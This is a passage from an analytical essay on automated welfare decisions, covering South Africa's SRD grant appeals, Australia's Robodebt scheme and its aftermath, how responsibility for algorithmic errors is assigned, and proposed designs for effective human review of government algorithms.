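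allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) reports that between 3 and 13 million more people could qualify if the ruling stands, and that the Treasury estimates the annual cost could rise from about R36 billion to R74 billion. Those estimates cover the whole ruling, including its orders on the value of the grant and the income limit, and do not separate out the cost of letting people explain a deposit.

### Why few appeals do not mean few errors

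The department responsible for the grant approved about 2 per cent of roughly 10 million appeals, according to George Herald (2024). The newspaper also reports about 112,000 approvals in the last financial year, which would be only 1.1 per cent of 10 million, so the two figures probably cover different periods. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the organisations challenging the rules put the rejection rate at 99 per cent in the appeal court and called it a "massive red flag".

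The same figure does not prove that the software is nearly always right, though an agency could read it that way. Many appellants may have had too much income, and appealing online takes little effort, but the ban on new evidence would have produced a high rejection rate even if the software had made many mistakes. A tribunal member who saw R3,200 in deposits and no invoice would have had little choice but to reject the appeal.

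Suppose an agency's software wrongly refuses 200,000 people, and one in ten of them, or 20,000, appeals. If the tribunal can look only at the original data and upholds 2 per cent of the appeals, 400 people win. If it can also consider new evidence and upholds 60 per cent, 12,000 win. The software made 200,000 errors in both cases, and the appeal figures leave out the 180,000 people who didn't appeal.

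Failed appeals can also discourage other people from appealing. The department's director of appeals, John Mokoele, told The Citizen that most appellants now realised that appealing "may not yield positive results". He attributed this to proper checks. Someone with a good case might draw the same conclusion and not appeal, and a fall in appeals would then look like an improvement in the software.

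Other people have no decision to appeal against because they cannot apply online. SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) reports campaigners' estimate that online-only access shuts out about 14 per cent of eligible people. They would find an online appeal no easier to use than an online application.

Estimates of wrongful refusals are much higher than the appeal figures suggest, but they are also uncertain. The organisations cited a 2021 research report which estimated that 35 per cent of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million of 13 million, were wrongly rejected. In the appeal court they gave a database error rate of 33 per cent. The 35 per cent was inferred from how out of date the employment data were and how often people changed jobs, and nobody had checked a sample of refused claims. Twala accepted that the databases wrongly excluded many people but did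 not adopt a percentage.

The error rate can't be worked out from the government's estimate that 18.3 million people fall below the income limit either. About 8 million people receive the grant, but the difference includes people who never applied. As with Australia's aged care assessments, measuring the error rate would require a random sample of cases, including refusals that nobody appealed.

Michigan's unemployment software, MiDAS, accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. Appeals had not exposed how often it was wrong, but according to The Contrarian, an audit found that 93 per cent of its flags were incorrect.

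A successful appeal may not bring money straight away. Both sides in the South African case accepted that 10 to 15 per cent of approved applicants went unpaid each month. SASSA blamed early problems with the system and incorrect bank or telephone details. These applicants no longer have to dispute their income, but they have to start again with an official who can find out why the payment has not arrived.

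## Who answers for a wrong decision

A successful appeal can get a citizen their money without anyone having to account for the mistake. Suppose the agency in the funeral case had asked a caseworker to confirm each refusal. The caseworker sees an income of R3,200 and a limit of R624, and clicks "confirm". A judge later finds the bank check unlawful, and people ask who was responsible.

The answer depends on which kind of responsibility is meant. Everyone whose actions contributed to the refusal has causal responsibility, including the caseworker who clicked, the programmer whose code added up the deposits and the minister who made the regulations. Moral responsibility belongs to those who deserve blame. Legal responsibility belongs to whoever the law requires to put things right, which is often the state, even if no official did anything wrong. Political responsibility is the duty to answer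 to parliament and the voters, and a minister may have it for mistakes they never heard about.

The fact that a caseworker's click helped to cause a refusal doesn't show that the caseworker deserves blame for it, though people easily assume that it does.

### Knowledge and control

Philosophers since Aristotle have generally excused people who did not know what they were doing or could not have done anything else. But someone who deliberately avoided finding out may deserve blame for their ignorance, and someone who would have suffered for acting differently still had a choice, though a harder one.

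The table applies these two conditions to the funeral claim, with some invented details about each person.

| Person | What they knew | What they could have done | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | The total and the limit, but not what the deposits were for | Refer the case to a supervisor and miss the day's target | Little |
| Manager | Several caseworkers had reported similar cases | Allow more time for each case and pass the reports on | Considerable, if the reports went no further |
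| Minister | Officials had warned that the check counted gifts as income | Change the regulations | Heavy |
| Designer | The regulations did not define income | Ask for a definition, or show each deposit on the screen | Some |
| Supplier | The software had failed to separate wages from gifts in tests | Tell the agency | Heavy, if it hid the results |

A small change in the facts can change how much blame each person deserves. If the woman had shown the caseworker the undertaker's invoice, the caseworker would deserve much more blame for confirming the refusal. If officials had kept their warnings from the minister, they would deserve most of the minister's moral blame, but the minister would still have to answer to parliament. The shares of blame also don't have to add up to 100 per cent. A supplier that hid its test results is no less at fault because the minister ignored a warning.

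The caseworker is most likely to hear about a citizen's circumstances, such as a funeral, but it is the minister who can change the rule. When knowledge and control belong to different people, each of them may have a fair excuse. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it, although Thompson did not think this excused everybody. Software involves more people in the decision, some of whom work for a company the citizen has never heard of.

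### Where the blame goes

Blame for a wrong decision can pass down to the caseworker who signed it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person a "moral crumple zone" if they take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and of those who chose it. Her examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, who had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

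*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes a case in Detroit in which police arrested a Black man solely because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. Although the police chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, he blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

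The detective was not simply a scapegoat, since arresting someone on the basis of such a match is wrong, and Green accepts that the investigation could have been more thorough. But the chief knew the error rate and had a say in whether the department used the system, so he meets the conditions for blame at least as clearly as the detective.

Blame can also shift to "the system". A caseworker who tells a citizen that the computer decided may be honestly describing the cause, as an Australian aged care assessor would be. Somebody who could have changed the software would be evading responsibility by saying the same thing. In a large agency, responsibility may disappear in this way even when nobody is dishonest. When Australia's employment department unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' payments, its policy staff and its lawyers had each assumed that the other group understood the problem.

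Responsibility can instead fall on the citizen, if they have to disprove the result. South African applicants had to get the government's own databases corrected. Even a good explanation may add to this burden. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) argues that explaining a decision to people afterwards may make them appear to have control over the algorithm when they don't. If the agency told the woman that she would have qualified with R2,576 less in her account, an outsider might think she should have arranged the funeral payment differently.

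### Green's case against required oversight

Many laws respond to these problems by requiring a person to oversee the algorithm. Green thinks this often makes matters worse, because people cannot reliably provide the oversight these laws require, but the requirement still reassures policymakers and the public. Agencies can therefore adopt tools that they would otherwise have to improve or abandon, and the overseer can be blamed if a tool causes harm.

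To find out what the rules require, Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world.

| Approach | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made solely by automated means | 20 | Article 22 of the EU's GDPR |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive that a person must make the final decision in high-impact cases |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

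None of the documents in the last group defines "meaningful" precisely. Green found the documents through searches, academic papers and news stories, so the proportions may not hold for human oversight policies in general. Ten of the 14 that emphasise discretion concern risk assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare, which Green included because they were controversial. The survey shows only what policies require, so the argument about their effects needs other evidence.

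Much of the research Green cites supports the claim that people are poor overseers of algorithms. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention. But there are exceptions. Green mentions the Allegheny hotline workers, who could check faulty scores against a family's records.

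Green also points out that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than people do, and then ask those people to check its predictions. This is a real difficulty with forecasts, when a caseworker sees only a score. It matters much less when the caseworker has independent evidence. With the funeral money, for example, a caseworker who is worse than the software at assessing 1,000 claims may still know the one fact that the software lacks.

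The best evidence that oversight makes flawed tools acceptable is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that the court's original worry returns if it does. In Austria, the public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when people criticised the algorithm, the service called it a mere "second opinion" for staff to review.

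In these cases institutions defended a tool by pointing to human oversight, but this doesn't show that the tools would have disappeared without that defence. South Africa introduced its bank check with no caseworker to point to, so governments evidently also adopt flawed systems without this reassurance. The defence is also sometimes partly true. Allegheny County said its tool had few unintended adverse effects because workers used their own discretion, and the workers did stop the tool from widening the racial gap.

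The claim that oversight shifts accountability to frontline staff relies heavily on the Detroit case. Green adds that requiring oversight would make agency leaders less accountable even if the oversight worked well. That doesn't have to follow, because a law can hold the caseworker responsible for how they handle a case and the agency head responsible for choosing the tool. The argument is strongest against a rule that requires a signature but sets no conditions on the tool. Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before they use it.

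### What a named official adds

A defender of human oversight could reply that a citizen needs somebody to argue with. An official who has to sign and explain a refusal needs reasons for it, so the citizen knows what to dispute and where to send the objection. The official can also decline to sign, and a manager would find it hard to overlook 50 unsigned decisions in a month.

Naming an official on a decision letter works only if that official can act on an objection. Australia's aged care delegates sign funding decisions but are not allowed to depart from the tool's result, so naming them does little for the older person beyond giving them someone to be angry with. A letter could instead name both a caseworker who can reconsider the facts and a senior official who answers for the rule. Agencies may resist this because senior officials would receive many letters, but the officials would learn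 from them how the rule was working.

Robodebt shows what can happen when an agency sends out debt notices that nobody has checked.

### How Robodebt made debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Judge Beach (2026) explains that the government spread income figures from the tax office evenly over a period to get an assumed income for each fortnight, then compared this with what the person had reported when claiming benefits.

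Suppose a man earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, $13,000 in all. He then loses his job, claims a benefit, and truthfully reports no earnings for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging his earnings over the year gives $500 a fortnight. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $100 (a simplified rule), he would seem to have been overpaid by $200 in each of the 13 fortnights he claimed, leaving him with a debt of $2,600 that he does not owe.

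Averaging earnings works for people whose earnings are steady, but benefit recipients often have casual or part-time work. Justice Murphy, who approved the first settlement of a class action over the scheme, said this should have been "obvious" to the government, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021).

Officers had previously checked such discrepancies themselves, for example by asking an employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the discrepancy. If they did not provide enough information, Beach says, the government determined that they owed the money. It then took repayments from their later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. Someone who had thrown away their old payslips could therefore be given a debt without any official having found that they had been overpaid.

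This also allowed the scheme to grow quickly. LSJ, an Australian law journal, reports that it went from a limited release to more than 20,000 notices a week in the lead-up to Christmas 2016. If officers had spent half an hour checking each notice, the work would have needed about 270 full-time staff, which is a lot but not impossible for a scheme of this size.

Beach says the government unlawfully asserted debts totalling at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, had just finished maternity leave in 2017 when the government took $11,500 from her bank account, even though she had agreed to a payment plan. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that she told AAP she could not then afford medical care for her daughter.

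### Warnings that did not stop it

Staff did notice that something was wrong. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) that she had warned senior management in early 2017 about debts the system was getting wrong. Frontline staff had the knowledge that blame requires, but hardly any control. The commission recommended "genuine and receptive consultation with frontline staff" on new programs and better ways for managers to respond to their feedback. It also thought senior staff should spend some time in frontline service.

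Appeals did not stop the scheme either. Beach notes that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, and that the government continued despite these decisions and legal advice. A person who won could escape their own debt, but thousands of others kept receiving notices calculated in the same way. The Royal Commission recommended that the agency tell senior officials about tribunal cases that raise important legal issues, and that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-instance decisions on social security. These recommendations show a weakness in the case for a named official, since a point of appeal can correct individual results without anybody correcting the rule that produced them.

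### Who was held responsible

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023. Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the Commission's description of Robodebt as "neither fair nor legal". Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the Commission also criticised "the lengths to which public servants were prepared to go to oblige ministers". A sealed chapter referred individuals for further investigation, six of them to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

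The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) at first declined to investigate the Robodebt referrals. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reports that NACC said in 2024 it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not impose a sanction or give victims a remedy. NACC's inspector then found that the commission's head should have withdrawn because of a conflict of interest. According to Mondaq's *The NACC confirms investigation of 6 referrals from the Robodebt Scheme*, a former High Court judge reconsidered the decision and reversed it. Separately, in 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service code of conduct.

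In findings published on 11 March, NACC (2026) concluded that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials of the Department of Social Services in 2015, while they were preparing a Cabinet submission on the proposal. Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during an investigation of the scheme in 2017. Neither finding addresses who was to blame for averaging itself, because NACC's task, as its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains, was to examine specific events and not the whole scheme.

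The NACC cleared the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had been social services minister in 2015. The Royal Commission had referred him for knowingly allowing Cabinet to be misled. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC instead blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading. Morrison said ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice and that this advice had been wrong, according to AAP's *Grossly disappointing robodebt victim's despair*.

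This appeals to the knowledge condition, and the finding against Withnell gives it some support, because a deceived department cannot advise a minister properly. But ignorance is a better defence against a charge of corruption than against one of carelessness, since an official can be innocent of corruption and still have failed to ask an obvious question. Beach wrote of "ministerial incompetence" and of a failure by ministers and public servants to find out that the scheme was unlawful. A lack of knowledge does not remove political responsibility either. Morrison had apologised for the scheme as prime minister in June 2020, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision* (2024).

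NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It concluded that it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove the alleged offences beyond reasonable doubt, and that a criminal court could not hear key admissions they made during the investigation. An inquiry of this kind may find out more than a police investigation would but leave prosecutors with less usable evidence. De Somerville called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

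The legal responsibility fell on the Australian government. When Justice Murphy approved a settlement of about $112 million in 2021, he was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. He thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence, and the claimants added a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew they were acting unlawfully or was reckless about it. In June 2026 Justice Beach approved a further $475 million in compensation. The court never tried the misfeasance claim, so the settlement does not prove it against any official. The government pays the compensation, not the people who designed or defended the scheme.

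Some of the institutional changes are still incomplete. In *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek say the government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle, but the Royal Commission's list has 57. The government's figure covers only the numbered recommendations and omits a proposal to repeal the exemption that keeps Cabinet documents out of reach of freedom of information requests. Those documents could help show what ministers knew. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March 2026), the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions.

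Robodebt only partly supports Green's argument. The formal findings reached senior officials, and no frontline worker took the blame for the system's failures, perhaps because none had signed the debts. But even without a frontline overseer to blame, findings against two individuals came more than six years after the scheme ended. Meanwhile, recipients had to prove the system wrong.

### Whether the public blames officials less

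An official may follow a recommendation partly because they expect it to protect them if something goes wrong. Alex Albright found signs of this in bail decisions in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50 per cent more likely in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges expected less blame for a mistake if they had followed the recommendation, though the public might not have blamed them less.

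Researchers asked representative samples of 923 and 1,842 Americans to read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver later drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge. The researchers randomly varied whether the judge had decided alone or with advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and whether the judge had followed the advice.

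On a 100-point scale, participants put about 9 points more blame on a judge who had followed an algorithm's recommendation of probation than on one who had decided alone. They put about 6 points more blame on a judge who had rejected its recommendation of prison. They also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame they put on the judge.

These effects are small and may not be reliable. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a new sample, they found no significant difference between a judge who had an algorithm's advice and one who didn't. They found some evidence that people saw a judge who followed the algorithm as giving up a judge's duty to think independently. People who trusted experts more tended to blame a judge more for going against the algorithm's advice.

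*The algorithm let them do it the algorithm helped them do it*, by contrast, reports that participants held a human decision-maker less responsible for apparently biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare when an AI system had contributed. They did so even though they did not expect algorithms to be very accurate in these fields. The reduction was about as large as with a human adviser.

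The type of mistake may explain the difference. People might readily believe that a biased decision came from the adviser, whereas the judge in the other experiment took a visible risk and somebody died. In both studies, though, advice from an algorithm affected blame about as much as advice from a person did, so an algorithm probably won't protect an official from blame any more than a human adviser would.

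Making the system explainable may not change much either. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), explainability had no effect on how much people blamed an AI system, its developers or its users. People did blame designers and users more when they thought about whether the outcome was unfair or harmful.

These experiments measure whom people blame, and people can blame the wrong person. A judge has far more authority than most caseworkers, so a participant who blames the judge for following bad advice may be right. The same blame would be unfair to a caseworker who could see only a score and had four minutes to decide. Elish's crumple zone is about this gap between the blame people receive and the blame they deserve, and a survey can measure only the blame they receive. The experiments also describe an identifiable person making one decision, while Robodebt produced hundreds of thousands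 of debts with no identifiable decision-maker.

### Who repairs errors on a large scale

Holding somebody responsible for a wrong decision doesn't by itself repay the people who lost money. When software applies the same mistake to everyone, the agency could in principle find all the affected cases and correct them without waiting for complaints. The Australian government did some of this in 2020, when it reduced to zero every debt it had based wholly or partly on income averaging.

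Compensation for the harm has been slower, and people have had to register for it. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people have registered, fewer than a third of those against whom the government had asserted unlawful debts. After the company that funded the case takes its $35 million, about $440 million remains. That would be roughly $3,500 each if every claimant qualified, although the amounts will vary. Any money left at the end of the scheme goes back to the government.

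The settlement also covers some people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of a Robodebt victim. Beach said that there were many documented deaths connected to the debts, and that no sum could be adequate.

Under the ordinary rules, the government might have taxed the compensation or counted it as income and cut people's benefits. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax, recovery arrangements and income* promises laws to prevent this and says the first payments should arrive before the end of 2026.

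Most government mistakes never lead to a class action. Australia has other remedies for them, including a scheme that compensates people for defective administration, discretionary "act of grace" payments, and the power to waive a debt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Government agencies unfair and unreasonable in administering financial remedies* (2026) criticises how four agencies have used these remedies, including Services Australia, which pays benefits. The Ombudsman found instances of administration that was "defensive, passive, secretive, inconsistent and untimely". The agencies did not make it easy to claim or take the initiative in repairing large-scale errors.

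He thought the same problems were almost certainly happening elsewhere in the public service, but he had investigated only these four agencies. Agencies also have an awkward incentive, because they pay less compensation when few people can manage the claims process. Someone wrongly refused by software may never learn of the error they could claim for.

Services Australia also unlawfully divided people's earnings between different benefit fortnights, a practice known as income apportionment, from about 2003 to December 2020, which was longer than Robodebt lasted. According to Austaxpolicy, the Ombudsman found that Services Australia and its parent department should have made more progress in identifying the people affected. Correcting the mistake may be difficult, since the right payment can depend on exactly when somebody earned the money, and many people will not have kept payslips from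 2005. The agencies accepted all eight of the Ombudsman's recommendations, including one to consider every option for a fair remedy.

The Ombudsman also wants agencies to give staff guidance on how to explain such errors and any delay in fixing them. Without it, a caseworker who had no part in the original calculation may have to tell a caller that the agency knows their debt could be wrong, but be unable to say when anyone will check it.

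## Ways to make human review effective

Somebody has to check a debt again before a caseworker can tell a caller whether it is correct. Agencies can organise these checks in five main ways, and can combine them.

| Arrangement | Who acts | On what information | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override with recorded reasons | The caseworker | The file, the recommendation and what the citizen says | Time to write the reasons |
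| Escalation | A second official | The same file, or new evidence if they ask for it | A second assessment of each referred case |
| Judging first | The caseworker | The file alone, and only then the algorithm's result | A full human assessment of every case |
| Monitoring | An audit team | Overrides, complaints and reversed decisions across many cases | Analysts, and records that allow comparison |
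| Publication of rules | Claimants, advisers and researchers | The rules, and the data in a particular case | Documentation, and some risk of gaming |

### Reasons for an override

A written reason shows a supervisor, a court or the citizen what the caseworker relied on. The agency can also compare reasons across cases to find faults in its system. If 40 caseworkers in one month write that a deposit was for a funeral, the agency learns that its income check is faulty.

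If an agency demands reasons only for overrides, the extra paperwork may discourage caseworkers from making them. The agency could instead ask for full reasons in a random tenth of cases, whatever the caseworker decided, and a one-line note on any override outside that sample. Overriding the algorithm would then take hardly any longer than agreeing with it.

It is still unclear whether recording reasons improves decisions. Green lists written justification and supervisor approval among the measures that agencies already use but researchers still need to evaluate.

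### A second official

A supervisor who has to approve every override sees the cases where the caseworker disagreed with the algorithm, but never the wrong results that the caseworker accepted. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a more even-handed procedure in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

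Berger and colleagues compared this with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgments on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. The tie-break procedure was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases. None of the datasets came from casework. The researchers also combined judgments that people had made separately, so the pairs never worked together.

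If the two people are equally accurate and everyone's mistakes are independent, the accuracy of the procedure is:

accuracy = ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a

Here h is the share of cases each person gets right, and a is the share the AI gets right. The first term covers cases that the first person and the AI both get right. The other two cover disagreements in which the second person sides with whichever is right. If h is 70 per cent and a is 80 per cent, the procedure is right in 82.6 per cent of cases, slightly more than the AI alone, and 38 per cent of cases need the second person.

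The tie-break procedure is worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Out of 1,000 cases, this AI gets 200 wrong, and one person deciding alone would get 140 of those right. Under the procedure, both people have to be right, which happens in only 98. In the real data too, when the AI was wrong, the procedure was right about 12 percentage points less often than people who had received the AI's advice. It did better overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time.

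A citizen whose circumstances the software handles badly could therefore be worse off under the more accurate procedure. An agency could reduce this problem by having the second official telephone the citizen or ask for documents instead of rereading the same file. The second official's experience also matters. People gained about 6 to 17 points over AI advice alone when a high performer broke their ties, and lost 1 to 3 points when a low performer did. Experienced staff are expensive, but they would review only the disputed cases.

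### Judging the case first

The tie-break procedure depends on the caseworker reaching a view before seeing the software's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this order matters. In an online experiment, 150 members of the public read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. About half gave their judgment before seeing the AI's assessment, and the rest gave it afterwards.

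| Participants whose own judgment was right | Judged before seeing the AI's assessment | Judged after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| In the case the AI got wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| In both cases the AI got right | 35.1% | 63.2% |

Judging before seeing the AI's assessment protected people from bad advice, but it also meant they missed out on good advice. The protection did not last. Once they saw the AI's wrong assessment and could confirm or change their own judgment, only 43.2 per cent chose the right answer, compared with 34.2 per cent of people who had seen the AI's assessment from the start. That difference could easily be due to chance. An agency that has caseworkers judge first should therefore keep their first judgment on record and let somebody else settle any disagreement with the AI.

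Assessing every case fully before seeing the software's score takes up much of the time the software was supposed to save. Staff with long queues may enter a hasty guess just to see the score. An agency might reasonably require staff to judge first only in cases where the software proposes to stop someone's income.

Results from lay people judging guilt may not apply in a benefits office. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people have to account for their decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier make a related criticism of the EU AI Act. The Act tells developers to make users aware of automation bias, but in their view it does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of it. For example, warning caseworkers about the bias does not change a screen that shows them the score before the file.

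### Monitoring many decisions

An audit team can see patterns that no single caseworker would notice. Green recommends tracking overrides to check for racial disparities and cites research showing that judges' use of algorithms can change over time. A tool that has passed its tests may therefore need to be tested again later.

Each source of information has gaps. Overrides show only the errors that caseworkers noticed and were willing to challenge. Complaints and reversed decisions leave out everyone who did not complain or appeal. A reversal is better evidence of error than a complaint, because somebody has examined the case.

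Monitoring also fails if nobody has to act on what it finds. Australia's tribunal repeatedly rejected Robodebt's income averaging, but the scheme continued. An agency could, for example, commit in advance to suspending a rule after three reversals on the same ground unless a named senior official publishes reasons for keeping it. The case for monitoring rests mainly on such failures, which show what agencies missed but not how many errors a monitoring team would have prevented.

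### Rules that outsiders can reproduce

To reproduce a result, an outsider needs the version of the rule in force on the day, the definitions of its terms and the data the agency used. Test cases with the correct answers would also let an adviser check that their copy of the calculation matched the agency's. For South Africa's bank check, all this would fit on a page. For a system with thousands of interacting rules, of the kind Rystrøm and colleagues describe, the agency would probably have to publish software that people could run.

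Publishing a trained model is harder because the model may reveal personal information from its training data or help people avoid a fraud check. The agency could give independent auditors access under confidentiality terms, but a claimant would then have to rely on the auditors.

Reproducing a result shows that the agency followed its rule, but not that the rule is fair or the entries are true. An exact copy of the bank check would still count the funeral money as income, but it would let an adviser see why and find other people with the same problem.

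Outsiders have already done some of this work. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites an audit in which Escher and Banovic checked benefit eligibility calculators for potential errors. Such audits are evidence that outsiders can check rules, but they don't show whether agencies correct them afterwards.

### Trials with public officials

We know of no trial from 2025 or 2026 that randomly assigned public officials to one of these five arrangements and measured whether their decisions improved. One may exist, but agencies that adopt these arrangements mostly rely on laboratory experiments and common sense.

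The nearest evidence is *Better Together?*, the field experiment in child protection, which randomised access to a tool while workers kept full discretion with or without it. Children whose cases came to teams with access had 21 per cent fewer injury-related hospital admissions. The workers decided in teams of about five and had information that the algorithm lacked, and the researchers think both features may have been crucial. The tool also improved equity more in larger teams, but this is only weak evidence for group review because the agency did not assign workers to teams at random.

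*Due Process on Hold* describes another randomised trial, in which caseworkers answered factual questions with help from a chatbot. The chatbot was useful when it was accurate. The trial is relevant to whether staff should have such a tool, but it did not compare ways of reviewing the chatbot's answers.

*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a paper on college advising, argues that experiments with online workers don't capture what real decision-makers know or how complex their institutions are. It suggests randomly assigning advisers to students to separate the effect of the adviser's discretion from that of the tool. A benefits agency could similarly choose at random which teams judge a case before seeing its score. Such a trial should run for months, since staff may trust a tool more or less as they get used to it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm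 Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design such experiments.

Agencies could also run cheaper tests with invented cases. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, participants classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy. They gave an initial answer, saw a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong, and could then change their answer. The same design would show how often caseworkers abandon a correct judgment for bad advice.

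### What a low override rate can mean

Officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess the risk that prisoners will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of those it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures do not establish that officials defer blindly to the system, because the 3.2 per cent covers all its ratings, most of which may be correct ratings of low risk. A high-risk rating can also be reasonable when most people who receive it do not reoffend, just as it can be reasonable to warn drivers about a dangerous road when most of them will not crash.

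A low override rate has at least three possible explanations. The tool may be good, staff may defer to it, or staff may see its errors but expect trouble if they disagree. An agency could tell these apart by extending the kind of blind reassessment that would measure the error rate of Australia's aged care algorithm.

1. Draw 400 recent cases at random, including cases in which nobody objected to the result.
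2. Remove the algorithm's result, the original decision and any notes that reveal them.
3. Give each file to two caseworkers, who decide it separately in the usual amount of time.
4. Give the same file, with the algorithm's result, to a third caseworker. Promise that no manager will see who disagreed, and ask for no written justification.
5. Compare all the decisions with the algorithm's results.

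Either deference or fear could make the original staff override less often than the blind reviewers, and the third caseworker is there to tell the two apart. Suppose the original override rate was 3 per cent. The invented figures below show what the agency might find.

| Share of cases | Good tool | Deference | Penalty for disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind reviewers disagree with each other | 8% | 8% | 8% |
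| Blind reviewers disagree with the algorithm | 8% | 20% | 20% |
| Reviewers who see the result, with no penalty, disagree with it | 4% | 5% | 18% |

With 400 cases, an estimate of 20 per cent would have a margin of error of about 4 points either way, which is precise enough to distinguish these patterns. At half an hour per file, the three reviews would take 600 hours in total.

The test is seriously limited because reviewers can judge only what is in the file. If nobody recorded the funeral, the blind reviewers would refuse the woman's claim too, and the bank check would look accurate. Somebody should therefore telephone the citizens in a smaller random group and ask what the file left out. Reviewers and software may also share a bias, so agreement between them does not prove that a decision is right. When the test finds a wrong decision, the agency should correct it.

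### Proof before adoption and distrust afterwards

Green proposes that agencies do much of this testing before they adopt an algorithm. An agency would first have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable. Some uses would be unacceptable however accurate the software was. For the rest, the role of the algorithm would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Decisions that need little discretion could be left mostly to a trustworthy algorithm, and people alone should decide when discretion matters and the algorithm is unreliable. In cases between these, people would decide by default, and the algorithm could help only if tests showed that it improved their decisions.

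The tests would start with lay people, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then move to practitioners in a laboratory. The agency would then publish its case and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The agency could not use the tool with staff oversight as the safeguard unless evidence showed that staff could oversee it.

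This would probably have caught the problem with the South African bank check, since a trial with a few hundred real bank statements would have turned up gifts and one-off payments. A trial would be less good at predicting whether staff become complacent later, so Green also wants monitoring after adoption. Elected councillors may not protect benefit claimants very well if claimants are unpopular with voters. The agency would have to justify only the algorithm, so it could keep a manual process that is worse. Green points out that rejecting an algorithm leaves other reforms open, but the proposal doesn't require the agency to try them.

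Johann Laux, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, assumes that the people who oversee AI may be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies use elections, courts and the separation of powers to limit the damage officials can do, and Laux would apply the same distrust to overseers. They would have to justify their role and show that they are competent. Auditors would rotate to keep them from becoming too close to the organisations they check. Groups would make some decisions, and oversight bodies would have limited powers and check one another. Citizens could appeal, and the public could see how the oversight worked.

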